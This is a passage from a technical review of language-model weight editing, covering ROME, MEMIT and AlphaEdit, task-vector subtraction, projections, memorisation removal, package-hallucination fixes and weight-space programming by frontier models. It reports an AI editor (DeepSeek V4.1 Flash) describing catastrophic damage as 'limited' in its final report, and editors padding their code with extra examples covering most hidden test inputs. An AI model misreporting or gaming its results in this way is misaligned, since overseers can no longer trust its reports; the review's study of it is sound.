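As in the Space Needle example, the outputs for other keys change in proportion to each key's overlap with k. The output for an unrelated key, q = (0.6, 0.8), changes by 0.6r, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). The output for a third key, (0, 1), which has no overlap with k, doesn't change.

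Suppose the editor protects q. The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting k onto that direction gives (0.64, −0.48), and scaling this up so that k's output still changes by the full r gives the row (1, −0.75). The output for q now stays the same, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But the output for the third key, which the first edit left alone, changes by −0.75r, from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25).

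ROME's softer protection falls in between. Adding q to the covariance once, so that C = I + qqᵀ, changes the row to (1, −0.29):

| Update | Edited key (1, 0) | Key (0.6, 0.8) | Key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | r | 0.6r | 0 |
| Second key added once to C | r | 0.37r | −0.29r |
| Second key protected by projection | r | 0 | −0.75r |

As q's count in C grows, ROME's row approaches (1, −0.75). Projection gives this limit, where the protected key has infinite weight.

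Protecting a key causes larger side effects when that key resembles the edited one. If the editor had to protect (0.96, 0.28) instead, the row would be (1, −3.43), and the third key's output would change more than three times as much as the edited key's. The editor couldn't protect a key pointing in exactly the same direction as k.

The example requires the edit to succeed in full, but AlphaEdit's actual formula does not. Because the formula penalizes large updates, it would produce only 39% of r when protecting (0.6, 0.8) and 7% when protecting (0.96, 0.28). In practice, a conflict between an edit and a protected key can weaken the edit as well as cause damage elsewhere.

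A real layer has many more dimensions, so an update has much more room to avoid the protected keys without hitting others. But the protection still covers only the sampled keys. All three methods sample keys from Wikipedia, and AlphaEdit has to place its whole update in directions that those samples barely use. If computer code or casual conversation produces keys in some of the same directions, the update can change their outputs, and a test made of encyclopaedic facts would probably miss the change.

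### How much does the projection contribute?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit's projector on Llama 3 8B was close to the identity matrix, because it removed only the few dozen directions with eigenvalues above the default cut-off. When they switched the projector off and kept everything else the same, efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly changed over most of the range of settings they tried. Changing the strength of the size penalty made a large difference to all three, and performance collapsed at the weakest setting.

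They also lowered the cut-off so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. As the worked example suggests, the edit can need some of the same directions that protected keys use.

These results cast doubt on the explanation for AlphaEdit's success, not on whether it works. They are harder to reconcile with another experiment, in which Fang and colleagues added the projection to MEMIT and two other editors and reported an average gain of 28% in editing scores. The projection may help editors that lack AlphaEdit's size penalty. Yang and colleagues have a rival method to promote, but their comparison isolates the projector's effect within AlphaEdit, and it suggests that the theoretical guarantee explains little of AlphaEdit's success at its default settings.

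### What the editor has to choose

The formulas leave several decisions open, including which token to read the key from. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. The subject's last token worked best, and edits at earlier or later positions generalised less well, were less specific, or both. But the last token isn't always the one that matters most for recalling a fact. Their tracing showed that the model's recall of the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" depended mainly on "Windows", and that "Electric" mattered little to its recall of the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

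The choice of layers matters more for MEMIT than the earlier results on single edits might suggest. Editing more of the middle layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity, while editing late MLP layers or attention layers gave considerably worse results.

The editor also sets λ, the strength of preservation, and a limit on how far the target vector may move from the original. Suitable values vary between models. For GPT-J, MEMIT uses λ = 15,000 and a limit of 75% of the original vector's length. For the larger GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues used 20,000 and 30%. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) kept the GPT-J settings for that model, but for LLaMA it used λ = 4,000, a limit of 90% and layers 5 to 10. A comparison of two editing methods on a new model can therefore depend on how carefully each was tuned.

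### Models on which the method breaks down

The algebra needs only a matrix that turns keys into values, so in principle the matrix doesn't have to belong to a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several linear maps inside Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. The rest of the procedure is harder to transfer because it assumes that the key is at the expected token and that W's output goes straight into the residual stream.

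Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to newer models, making 2,000 edits to each. They used CounterFact and zsRE, a question-answering dataset. All figures are percentages, before and after editing:

| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 → 99.3 | 89.5 → 69.0 | 37.0 → 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 → 99.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 40.9 → 96.8 |
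| Gemma2-2B | 12.8 → 45.3 | 86.1 → 55.2 | 10.9 → 0.4 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 54.5 → 49.7 | 2.2 → 0.0 |

CounterFact counts an edit as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that chose between them at random would score about 50%, so Gemma2's 45% doesn't mean that nearly half the edits worked. Its efficacy and specificity both ended near 50%. On zsRE, where the model has to rank the right answer first, Gemma2 lost almost all the ability it had. The edits seem to have damaged the model without teaching it the new facts.

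Suresh and Hariharan think the likely cause is a normalisation step that Gemma2 applies after the MLP. AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, calculates the change needed in the residual stream and adds it to W's output. This is correct only if the output reaches the stream unaltered, but Gemma2 first divides it by the root mean square of its entries. For example, if the original output is (10, 0), normalisation turns it into (1.41, 0). If the edit adds (0, 1), the new output, (10, 1), becomes about (1.41, 0.14), so only 14% of the intended change reaches the residual stream. If the original output were small, normalisation would magnify the same edit instead. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by correcting the calculation for the normalisation step.

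Their explanation for Phi3 is weaker. They point out that it fuses some matrices that Llama stores separately. Fusing matrices can break code that looks them up by name, but it doesn't change what they compute. Phi3 also scored close to chance before any editing, which a working language model should not do when choosing between a true answer and a false one. A fault in the set-up seems at least as likely as a limit of AlphaEdit. They had already found one such fault with Gemma2, whose tokenizer added a start marker to each answer, which misaligned the scores.

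Other results suggest that AlphaEdit's performance varies between models even where it works. Yang and colleagues measured at least 99% efficacy on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B, but generalisation was 90% on Llama, 64% on Qwen and 76% on Olmo. Fang and colleagues themselves recorded only 71% efficacy on phi-1.5, an older and smaller relative of Phi3.

Two quick checks could catch many of these failures before anyone changes a weight. The first is to run the evaluation on the unedited model and confirm that it prefers true answers. The second is to add the intended change to W's output during a run and see whether the new answer appears. If it doesn't, a weight update that produces the same change won't make it appear either.

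## Changing a behaviour by subtracting, projecting or removing weights

ROME and its successors need a subject whose key they can compute and a new answer to store under it. Tendencies such as toxic language and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, have neither and can appear after almost any prompt. A passage memorised from the training data has a fixed beginning, but there is no correct text to replace it with. Researchers therefore look for weights, or directions among the weights, that promote the behaviour, and weaken them.

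### Subtracting a task vector

Fine-tuning can supply the direction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a copy of a model on a task and record how far every weight moved. With θ standing for all the weights, the result is a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

They then edit the original model by adding a multiple of it:

θ_new = θ_base + λτ

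Setting λ to 1 recreates the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. So to make a model less toxic, they first trained a copy to be more toxic, then applied a negative λ. For GPT-2 Large, they trained the copy on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 and tested a thousand outputs from each edited model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

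| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtract the toxicity vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tune on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Fine-tune to make toxic comments less probable | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The last model has the best toxicity score because it can no longer produce language at all.

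Researchers choose the strength λ by trial and error on held-out data. In experiments with image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues tried values up to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest that preserved 95% of the accuracy on a control task. In their largest classifier, average accuracy on the tasks they wanted to remove fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while control accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered control accuracy just as much but lowered accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9%.

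Subtraction worked less well when fine-tuning had barely improved performance on the task. Models that already show a behaviour strongly most need the edit, but fine-tuning can teach them little more of the behaviour, so their task vectors give no clear direction to subtract.

A task vector also contains everything else that changed during fine-tuning. According to *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtracting a plain toxicity vector from Llama 2 7B could not remove toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper instead compares the toxicity vector with the vectors of seven models fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part that the others don't share. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks, but it requires other models fine-tuned from the same base.

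Fierro and Roger (2025), who applied weight arithmetic to sycophancy, get a cleaner direction from two fine-tuned copies, one trained to show the behaviour and one trained to show its opposite:

τ = θ_sycophantic − θ_non-sycophantic

Whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the questions, cancels out, but accidental differences between the two sets of answers remain in τ. If the sycophantic answers were also shorter, subtracting τ might make the model more long-winded.

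### Projecting out a direction

A task vector can change every weight in the model. A projection is narrower, since it stops chosen matrices from writing along one direction in the residual stream. An editor might find that direction by running the model on toxic and harmless texts and taking the difference between the average activations. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

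W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W

The output of W′ has no component along u for any input. Other matrices can still write along u, so keeping u out of the residual stream entirely requires editing the token embeddings and the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer, along with any bias terms. Subtracting only a fraction of uuᵀ gives a weaker edit.

The side effects depend on what else the model represents in nearby directions. Suppose it uses another direction, b, for something harmless. A signal of strength 1 along b falls to

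1 − (u · b)²

The signal keeps 99% of its strength when the overlap is 0.1 and 64% when it is 0.6. ROME's correction is large only for keys that resemble the edited one, but a projection affects every input for which the matrix's output would have had a component along u.

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) uses ProFS, a projection method that removes several toxicity directions at once. In GPT-2 Medium, the effects of editing layers 11 to 24 one at a time roughly added up to the effect of editing them all, so the number of layers edited also sets the strength of the edit. Editing the higher layers reduced toxicity while preserving perplexity.

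### Removing neurons and connections

Geva and colleagues interpret neuron i as adding aᵢvᵢ to its MLP layer's output, where aᵢ is the neuron's coefficient and vᵢ is its value, or output vector. Setting vᵢ to zero removes the neuron. The editor needs examples of the behaviour to rank the neurons, and sets the strength of the edit by choosing how many to remove. Because of superposition, removing a neuron also removes any contribution it made to other behaviours.

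Scaling a neuron's contribution is gentler. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that changing the coefficients of selected value vectors reduced toxicity in one model but made no significant difference in four others. It also warns that such changes can make a model output "the" repeatedly, which a toxicity classifier scores as harmless.

BalancedSubnet removes individual MLP weights instead of whole neurons. It learns which weights to set to zero from two sets of text, one that the model should stop reciting and one that it should still predict well. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested it on OLMo-2 7B, using passages that the model almost always recited. Exact recitation fell to 6.0% on passages from the same source as the training examples, but only to 60.0%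 on historical quotations, which BalancedSubnet had not been trained on. BalancedSubnet learns by making the unwanted passages as improbable as possible, and the edited model often produced nonsense in their place. For example, given "Lorem Ipsum", it soon began repeating "measure".

Removing the connection between two neurons is less straightforward, since an ordinary transformer has no single weight for it. If an earlier neuron writes v and a later one reads along k, then, ignoring normalisation, their direct connection has strength k · v. An editor can bring this to zero with another projection:

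k′ = k − (k · v / |v|²) v

But the later neuron then also loses anything that other components write along v, so cutting an edge in the weights is less selective than patching the same edge during a circuit search.

### Rewriting a neuron's output vector

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, keep the neuron and change its output vector. They first looked for text that OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, could reproduce word for word. They quickly screened ten million sentences, always supplying the correct preceding text, and found 6,831 candidates. The model reproduced only 634 of these when it had to generate the 20-token continuation by itself.

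To suppress a passage, the method picks a token t in the continuation. It finds up to five MLP layers whose outputs favour t most, then up to five neurons in each that contribute strongly to the residual stream and have a marked effect on t. Let W_U be the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores, and u_t its column for t. The neuron's direct contribution to t's score is aᵢ(u_t · vᵢ). Ideally, an edit would change u_t · vᵢ by some amount δ and leave the corresponding product for every other token as it was. This is generally impossible with 4,096 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so the method uses the least-squares compromise:

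Δvᵢ = δ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_t

The score for t then moves by only a fraction of the requested amount:

c_t = u_tᵀ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_t

This fraction lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. Hakimi and colleagues request a contribution 20 times as large as the original and opposite in sign, a strength they chose through trials on 240 of the 634 passages. If the neuron originally favoured t, the result is

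new contribution = (1 − 21c_t) × old contribution

A contribution of 1 becomes −3.2 for a token with c_t = 0.2 but only drops to 0.58 for a token with c_t = 0.02, so the same setting can strongly suppress one token and leave another fairly probable.

The main version of the method therefore chooses which tokens to suppress. It estimates how much suppression each position offers relative to the size of the weight change, edits the best one, recalculates and repeats until it reaches a limit of 5 or 20 vector updates. Hakimi and colleagues then generated 21 continuations of each passage's opening, using several decoding methods, and counted the passage as recovered if any continuation closely matched the original. They compared the results with those from deleting the same neurons and from REVS, an earlier method that also edits output vectors.

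| Edit to OLMo-7B | Vector updates per passage | Passages recovered | Damage to the same tokens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete neurons chosen at one position | 2.8 | 87% | 2% |
| Rewrite those neurons' output vectors | 2.8 | 64% | 7% |
| Rewrite vectors at the best positions, budget of 5 | 5.0 | 24% | 19% |
| Rewrite vectors at the best positions, budget of 20 | 19.4 | 2% | 53% |
| REVS | 376 | 32% | 4% |

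The last column gives the share of the model's correct predictions that became wrong in other texts where the suppressed tokens are the right continuation. In one severe case, the edited model no longer predicted the "de" in the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This kind of damage hardly showed in general tests. With the budget of 5, the edit for a single passage changed average accuracy on three benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points.

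Low recovery can also hide a different fault. When Hakimi and colleagues raised the score of the end-of-text token instead of suppressing t, recovery fell to 18%, but the model stopped early on about 90% of the passages.

Output vector editing did not keep its advantage over REVS on other models. On Llama 2 7B, REVS left 14% of passages recoverable, compared with 58% and 18% for output vector editing at its two budgets, and the gap was wider on two smaller models. But REVS did far more general damage to Llama 2, lowering accuracy on factual questions by 8.8 points, while output vector editing had almost no effect. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because Hakimi and colleagues developed their settings on OLMo-7B, and REVS ran with fixed settings, some of which exceeded the size of Llama 2's vocabulary.

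All these figures come from restoring the original weights after each passage. In a separate experiment, the researchers edited 100 passages one after another without restoring anything, and repeated this in three different orders. Perplexity began at 16.6, and the table gives averages over the three runs:

| Method | Suppressed after 50 passages | Rise in perplexity | Suppressed after 100 passages | Rise in perplexity |
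|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, budget of 5 | 92% | 1.3 | 98% | 52.9 |
| Output vector editing, budget of 20 | 100% | 3.2 | 100% | 255.2 |
| REVS | 88% | 1.0 | 89% | 2.1 |

"Suppressed" here refers only to the model's single most likely continuation. In the fuller test after 100 passages, 3.7%, 0.3% and 26.0% were recoverable, respectively.

The order of the edits mattered greatly. With the budget of 5, editing the same 100 passages raised perplexity by 1.5 in one order and by 107.7 in another. In the worst run with the budget of 20, accuracy on factual questions fell from 63.5% to 36.5%. The number of updates does not predict this damage. Output vector editing with the smaller budget made about 1/75 as many updates per passage as REVS, yet after 100 passages it had moved the weights about four times as far.

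### Removing recitation without a list of passages

Output vector editing can only suppress passages that the model is already known to recite. Merullo and colleagues tried to remove recitation in general by deleting the parts of a weight matrix that matter for very few texts.

They identify these parts by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss (its prediction error) rises as the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a memorised text is very sensitive to some directions, but these differ from text to text, so the directions used for recitation tend to look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. For example, if each of a thousand texts contributes a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, the average is 1. If one memorised text contributes 100 along a direction that the other 999 don't use, the average is only 0.1.

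Measuring curvature for every combination of weights would be impossibly expensive, so Merullo and colleagues use a standard approximation called K-FAC. They run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model, recording the input x to each matrix W and the gradient g of the loss with respect to its output. From these they compute

A = average of xxᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

If pᵢ are the eigenvectors of G and qⱼ those of A, W can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

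W = Σ mᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼᵀ, where mᵢⱼ = pᵢᵀWqⱼ

The curvature of each piece is approximately the product of the eigenvalues of pᵢ and qⱼ. The edit ranks the pieces by curvature, keeps enough of the highest to make up a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The calculation needs no memorised text, but the researchers used known examples of it to choose the layers and the share.

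Given the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage, the original model produced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model did so in 3.4%. On the historical quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, a much larger drop than with BalancedSubnet. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the edit removes the text permanently.

Curvature may not have been essential. A simpler edit, which deletes the smallest components in a matrix's singular value decomposition without using curvature, reduced recitation to 3.0% on passages and 17.5% on quotations. The curvature-based edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

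### Why arithmetic suffered

The curvature edit also changed abilities that nobody had meant to touch. These are accuracies for OLMo-2 7B, in percent:

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
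| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The edited model could still set up the calculation. In one GSM8K problem about sheep in three cities, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260.

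Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many arithmetic results, or it may calculate them with directions that few other tasks use. In either case, the directions used for arithmetic would have low average curvature, because little ordinary text depends on sums such as 80 + 160. The edit removes low-curvature directions regardless of their function, so it deletes these along with the ones used for recitation.

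Their measurements fit this account. Within the edited layers, simple arithmetic problems activated the low-curvature half of the directions relatively strongly, much as memorised text did, while questions that included the relevant fact activated them less. The edit changed accuracy on a common kind of fact, the largest city in a country, by at most a few points, but accuracy on a rarer kind, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78%. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that part of their explanation is speculation. A direction with low average curvature could belong to a precise general procedure for addition that most text doesn't require.

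BalancedSubnet did much less harm to school mathematics than the curvature edit, but it also left most of the quotations in place. Some recitation can therefore be removed with less damage to arithmetic, though the comparison doesn't show whether a method could remove as much recitation as the curvature edit and keep the arithmetic.

Some memorisation isn't worth keeping. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels. The curvature edit cut its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The random labels were useless, but a language model's rarely used directions also hold facts and arithmetic that its users want.

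### Invented software packages

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of the invented names and distribute malicious code to anyone who follows the recommendation. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to edit this tendency out of three models (DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) without making them less likely to recommend packages in general.

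Their method, BOUND, starts with 50 prompts that regularly lead the model to invent names. The researchers check each recommended name against PyPI, the main index of Python packages, and sort the names into real and invented. They then calculate which weight matrices most affect the model's preference for invented names, and train small LoRA corrections on the top five. This makes BOUND a localised form of fine-tuning. It minimises

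L = L_real + 0.15 L_invented + 0.03 L_preserve

The first term rewards listing the real packages, the second penalises listing the invented ones, and the third penalises changes to the model's other predictions on related prompts.

On the prompts used for editing, the average share of recommended names that were invented fell from 44.6% to 9.0%. On other prompts of the same kind, it fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. The effect was weaker on tasks less like the training task, with relative reductions of 34.0% when the models wrote installation commands and 12.8% when they wrote code. On HumanEval, a general programming test, each model's first-attempt success rate changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

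Liu and colleagues also recorded how many answers named at least one real package, which revealed several false successes. ROME cut the share of Llama 3.1's answers containing an invented package name from 83% to 16%. But the share containing a real one fell from 82% to 1%, and 43% of the few names the model still listed were invented, the same proportion as before. ROME was poorly suited to these prompts because they have no subject and no single right answer. Ordinary fine-tuning failed in the same way on Llama 3.1's installation commands, where the model invented no packages because it no longer named any.

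BOUND needs all three terms to avoid this. Removing the first cut the share of answers naming a real package from 82% to 15% on a sample of new prompts. Removing the third, despite its tiny weight, raised the share of invented names from 15% to 56%, worse than in the unedited models. The researchers did not measure whether the real packages were the right ones for the task.

The choice of matrices mattered here too. Training five randomly chosen matrices left 22% of names invented, compared with 15% for the five that BOUND selected. BOUND's score is closer to what an editor needs to know than the tracing that Hase and colleagues tested, because it estimates how much changing a matrix would shift the model's preference.

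## Having a language model write the edit

In the methods so far, people chose the form of the change in advance. ROME always adds a rank-one correction, and task arithmetic always adds or subtracts a multiple of the difference between two models' weights, so only the numbers vary. In weight-space programming, a frontier language model, called the editor, chooses the form too. It gets another network's weights in a Python session and a description of what should change. It can read and overwrite any weight and run the network a limited number of times, but it may not compute gradients or train the network. The editor decides what to measure, which weights to change and when to stop.

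### Stopping a model from looping

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi et al.) reports the best-known example, in which GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model that tended to repeat the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*), 85 of the model's first 96 test answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Astra had practice problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks and could use up to 50 rounds of forward passes (ordinary runs of the model). It traced the repetition to a direction that MLP layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream, and weakened that signal by changing 0.016% of the model's weights. The session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian magazine Инк.

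| Test of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (difficult mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The change in the last row probably explains most of the others. Only about 7% of the original model's MATH-500 answers finished, so its score of 7.9% mostly measured looping. After the edit, about 67% finished and 48.1% were correct. The model could apparently already solve many of these problems if it finished its reasoning. The rise in IFEval fits this explanation, since new mathematical knowledge wouldn't triple a model's score for following instructions.

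Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, a gain of four or five problems in 500. A second news report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

The Qwen comparison used the same generation settings before and after the edit. However, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite Curtis Pyke's critique that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings (the rules for choosing each next token). A user could therefore probably get part of the improvement by changing these settings instead of the weights. There is also little evidence about the repair's side effects. Ropinski and Kranz, in *Training Vision Models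 for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, point out that Takehi and colleagues judged edits only by their effect on the target behaviour.

### Writing a task from sixteen examples

Skianis and Likas ran a more controlled test in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave four editors a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and six tasks: finding antonyms, naming capitals, forming past tenses, translating English words into French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number.

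The model averages 89.3% on these tasks when it can learn from 16 solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. When the prompt contains only a query between the labels "Input" and "Output", the model scores between 0% and 3%, usually because it copies the query. The editors had to make it answer these bare prompts correctly. They received the 16 examples and 50 forward passes, and the software rejected any code that computed gradients or ran a training loop.

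| Method | Finished runs | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Median weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4,358,075 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| LoRA | 18 of 18 | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22,020,064 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 18 of 18 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494,018,107 |

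When an editor ran out of turns, the fourth column gives the score of its model as it stood at that point. Gemini was allowed 150 turns instead of 80 because it had finished only one of six runs within 80. Astra needed a median of 16 turns and cost about a dollar a run. None of the differences between the editors and fine-tuning was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so on finished runs the two approaches performed about equally well.

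The editors had an advantage, though, because they had already learned what antonyms and capitals are. In 34 of 69 runs, they wrote extra examples into their code, which together covered up to 98% of a task's hidden test inputs. Fine-tuning on these extra examples, excluding any that appeared in the test, reached between 88.2% and 90.7% accuracy. When Skianis and Likas barred the editors from using any examples beyond the 16, Gemini reached 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, while four kinds of fine-tuning reached between 86.5% and 88.2%. Under this restriction, Astra's accuracy at adding seven fell from 100% to 55.1%. In one earlier run, it had calculated the answers for every number from 0 to 999 and built the edit from those.

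### What the editors wrote

Most runs measured how the 16 examples shifted the residual stream at the end of the prompt, then wrote that shift, the in-context task vector v, into the weights. The sparsest edits stored v in a few MLP units that the model hardly used.

A unit in this model has two input vectors and one output vector. The editor sets both input vectors to αk, where k detects the end of a prompt in the test format and α controls how sharply the unit switches on. It sets the output vector to a scaled copy of v. If s = k · x measures how well the current input matches the detector, the unit adds

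v × s × silu(αs) / silu(α)

where silu is a smooth function that nearly removes negative numbers. A full match, s = 1, adds exactly v. With α = 5, a match of 0.1 adds only about 0.6% of v. In the Space Needle example, the correction was proportional to the overlap between keys, so an overlap of 0.1 would have let through 10%. The two input vectors make the new unit's response fall roughly with the square of the match, which protects unrelated text much better.

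Skianis and Likas inspected the weights of 87 finished edits. Of these, 32 used such units, 17 changed only output vectors and kept the existing keys, and 38 changed token embeddings or other matrices. Gemini, for example, replaced the embeddings of the two labels with those of "Country" and "Capital", so the model processed every query as a question about capitals. Like the Qwen repair, this edit let the model use an ability it already had.

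Other edits outperformed the original model with examples in its prompt. In one experiment, Gemini received a one-sentence description of each task and the test inputs without their answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, it wrote circuits that worked digit by digit and scored 100% on unseen numbers, compared with about 80% for the original model with 16 examples. Gemini also edited the larger Qwen2.5-7B to count the letters in a word by storing each token's length in the embeddings and adding the lengths with an attention head. This edit raised accuracy to 100%, compared with 85.7% for the original model with examples, but it changed 7.06 billion weights.

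An editor can therefore add a skill that it can write as a short program. General mathematical problem-solving is not such a skill, which may be why Astra improved Gemma so little. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, found a similar limit when they asked Astra to write small networks from scratch. Its networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with the 517 that Takehi and colleagues reported. Two models translated one of the networks back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. But when Astra wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, for which there is no obvious short program, they averaged 50% accuracy, whereas comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%.

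### Side effects

The detector in these edits mostly recognises the format of the prompt, not the task. In 23 runs that used working key-value units, the largest unit had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. An edit like this should do little harm to ordinary text, but it may interfere with other tasks in the same format and stop working when the wording changes. The measurements show all three effects:

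| Method | Accuracy with "Q" and "A" as labels | Points lost on the other five tasks | Perplexity (17.3 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.4% | 6.3 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.1% | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16.0% | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.8% | 7.3 | 17.5 |
| LoRA | 59.6% | 12.6 | 18.5 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 56.0% | 11.1 | 17.5 |

The third column measures how well the edited model learns the other tasks from 16 examples in the prompt. Gemini's edits caused an average loss of 13 points over 16 runs, two of which changed only 4,478 weights, so changing very few weights doesn't rule out interference. Fine-tuning caused about the same loss, and the other three editors caused less. The drop under a new wording is more specific to the editors. The original model still reached 89.1% with the same labels when given examples in the prompt.

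Some large edits caused a different problem by raising the model's perplexity. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised it by more than 5%, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did. Gemini wrote two arithmetic circuits without labelled examples, and each changed about 9.7 million weights. The circuit for doubling raised perplexity from 17.3 to 33.9, and the one for adding seven raised it to 752,686. With the second circuit, the model could add seven to every number in the test but could no longer produce ordinary text.

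The editor's own report can understate severe damage to the edited model. Skianis and Likas separately tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weights model, as the editor. It stored 235 countries and their capitals in the last MLP layer of the model it was editing. The edited model named every capital correctly, but its perplexity exceeded 10³⁵. DeepSeek's final report described the side effects as limited.

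An edit can also break an earlier one without overwriting its weights. After Gemini wrote antonyms into the model, accuracy on them was 90.5%. In a new session, without being told about that edit, Gemini added country capitals, and accuracy on antonyms fell to 0%. The antonym edit's weights were intact, but the second edit had changed the label embeddings, so the model now treated every word as a country. Skianis and Likas then repeated the second session, this time telling Gemini that an earlier edit existed. Gemini compared the weights with the original model's, found the conflict, and rewrote the keys of 12 of the 13 antonym units so that they no longer responded to countries. Accuracy was then 90.0% on antonyms and 86.0% on capitals. Each result comes from a single run.

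### Repairs with a penalty for damage

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built side effects into the score. Their benchmark has 42 tasks, 13 of which involve repairing a network, such as stopping a language model from looping or making it less sycophantic. They score each edit as

score = g × e^(−2.23d) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

Here g is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, d is the drop on other benchmarks, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers performance on other benchmarks by 10 percentage points scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 before the two small deductions for budget use.

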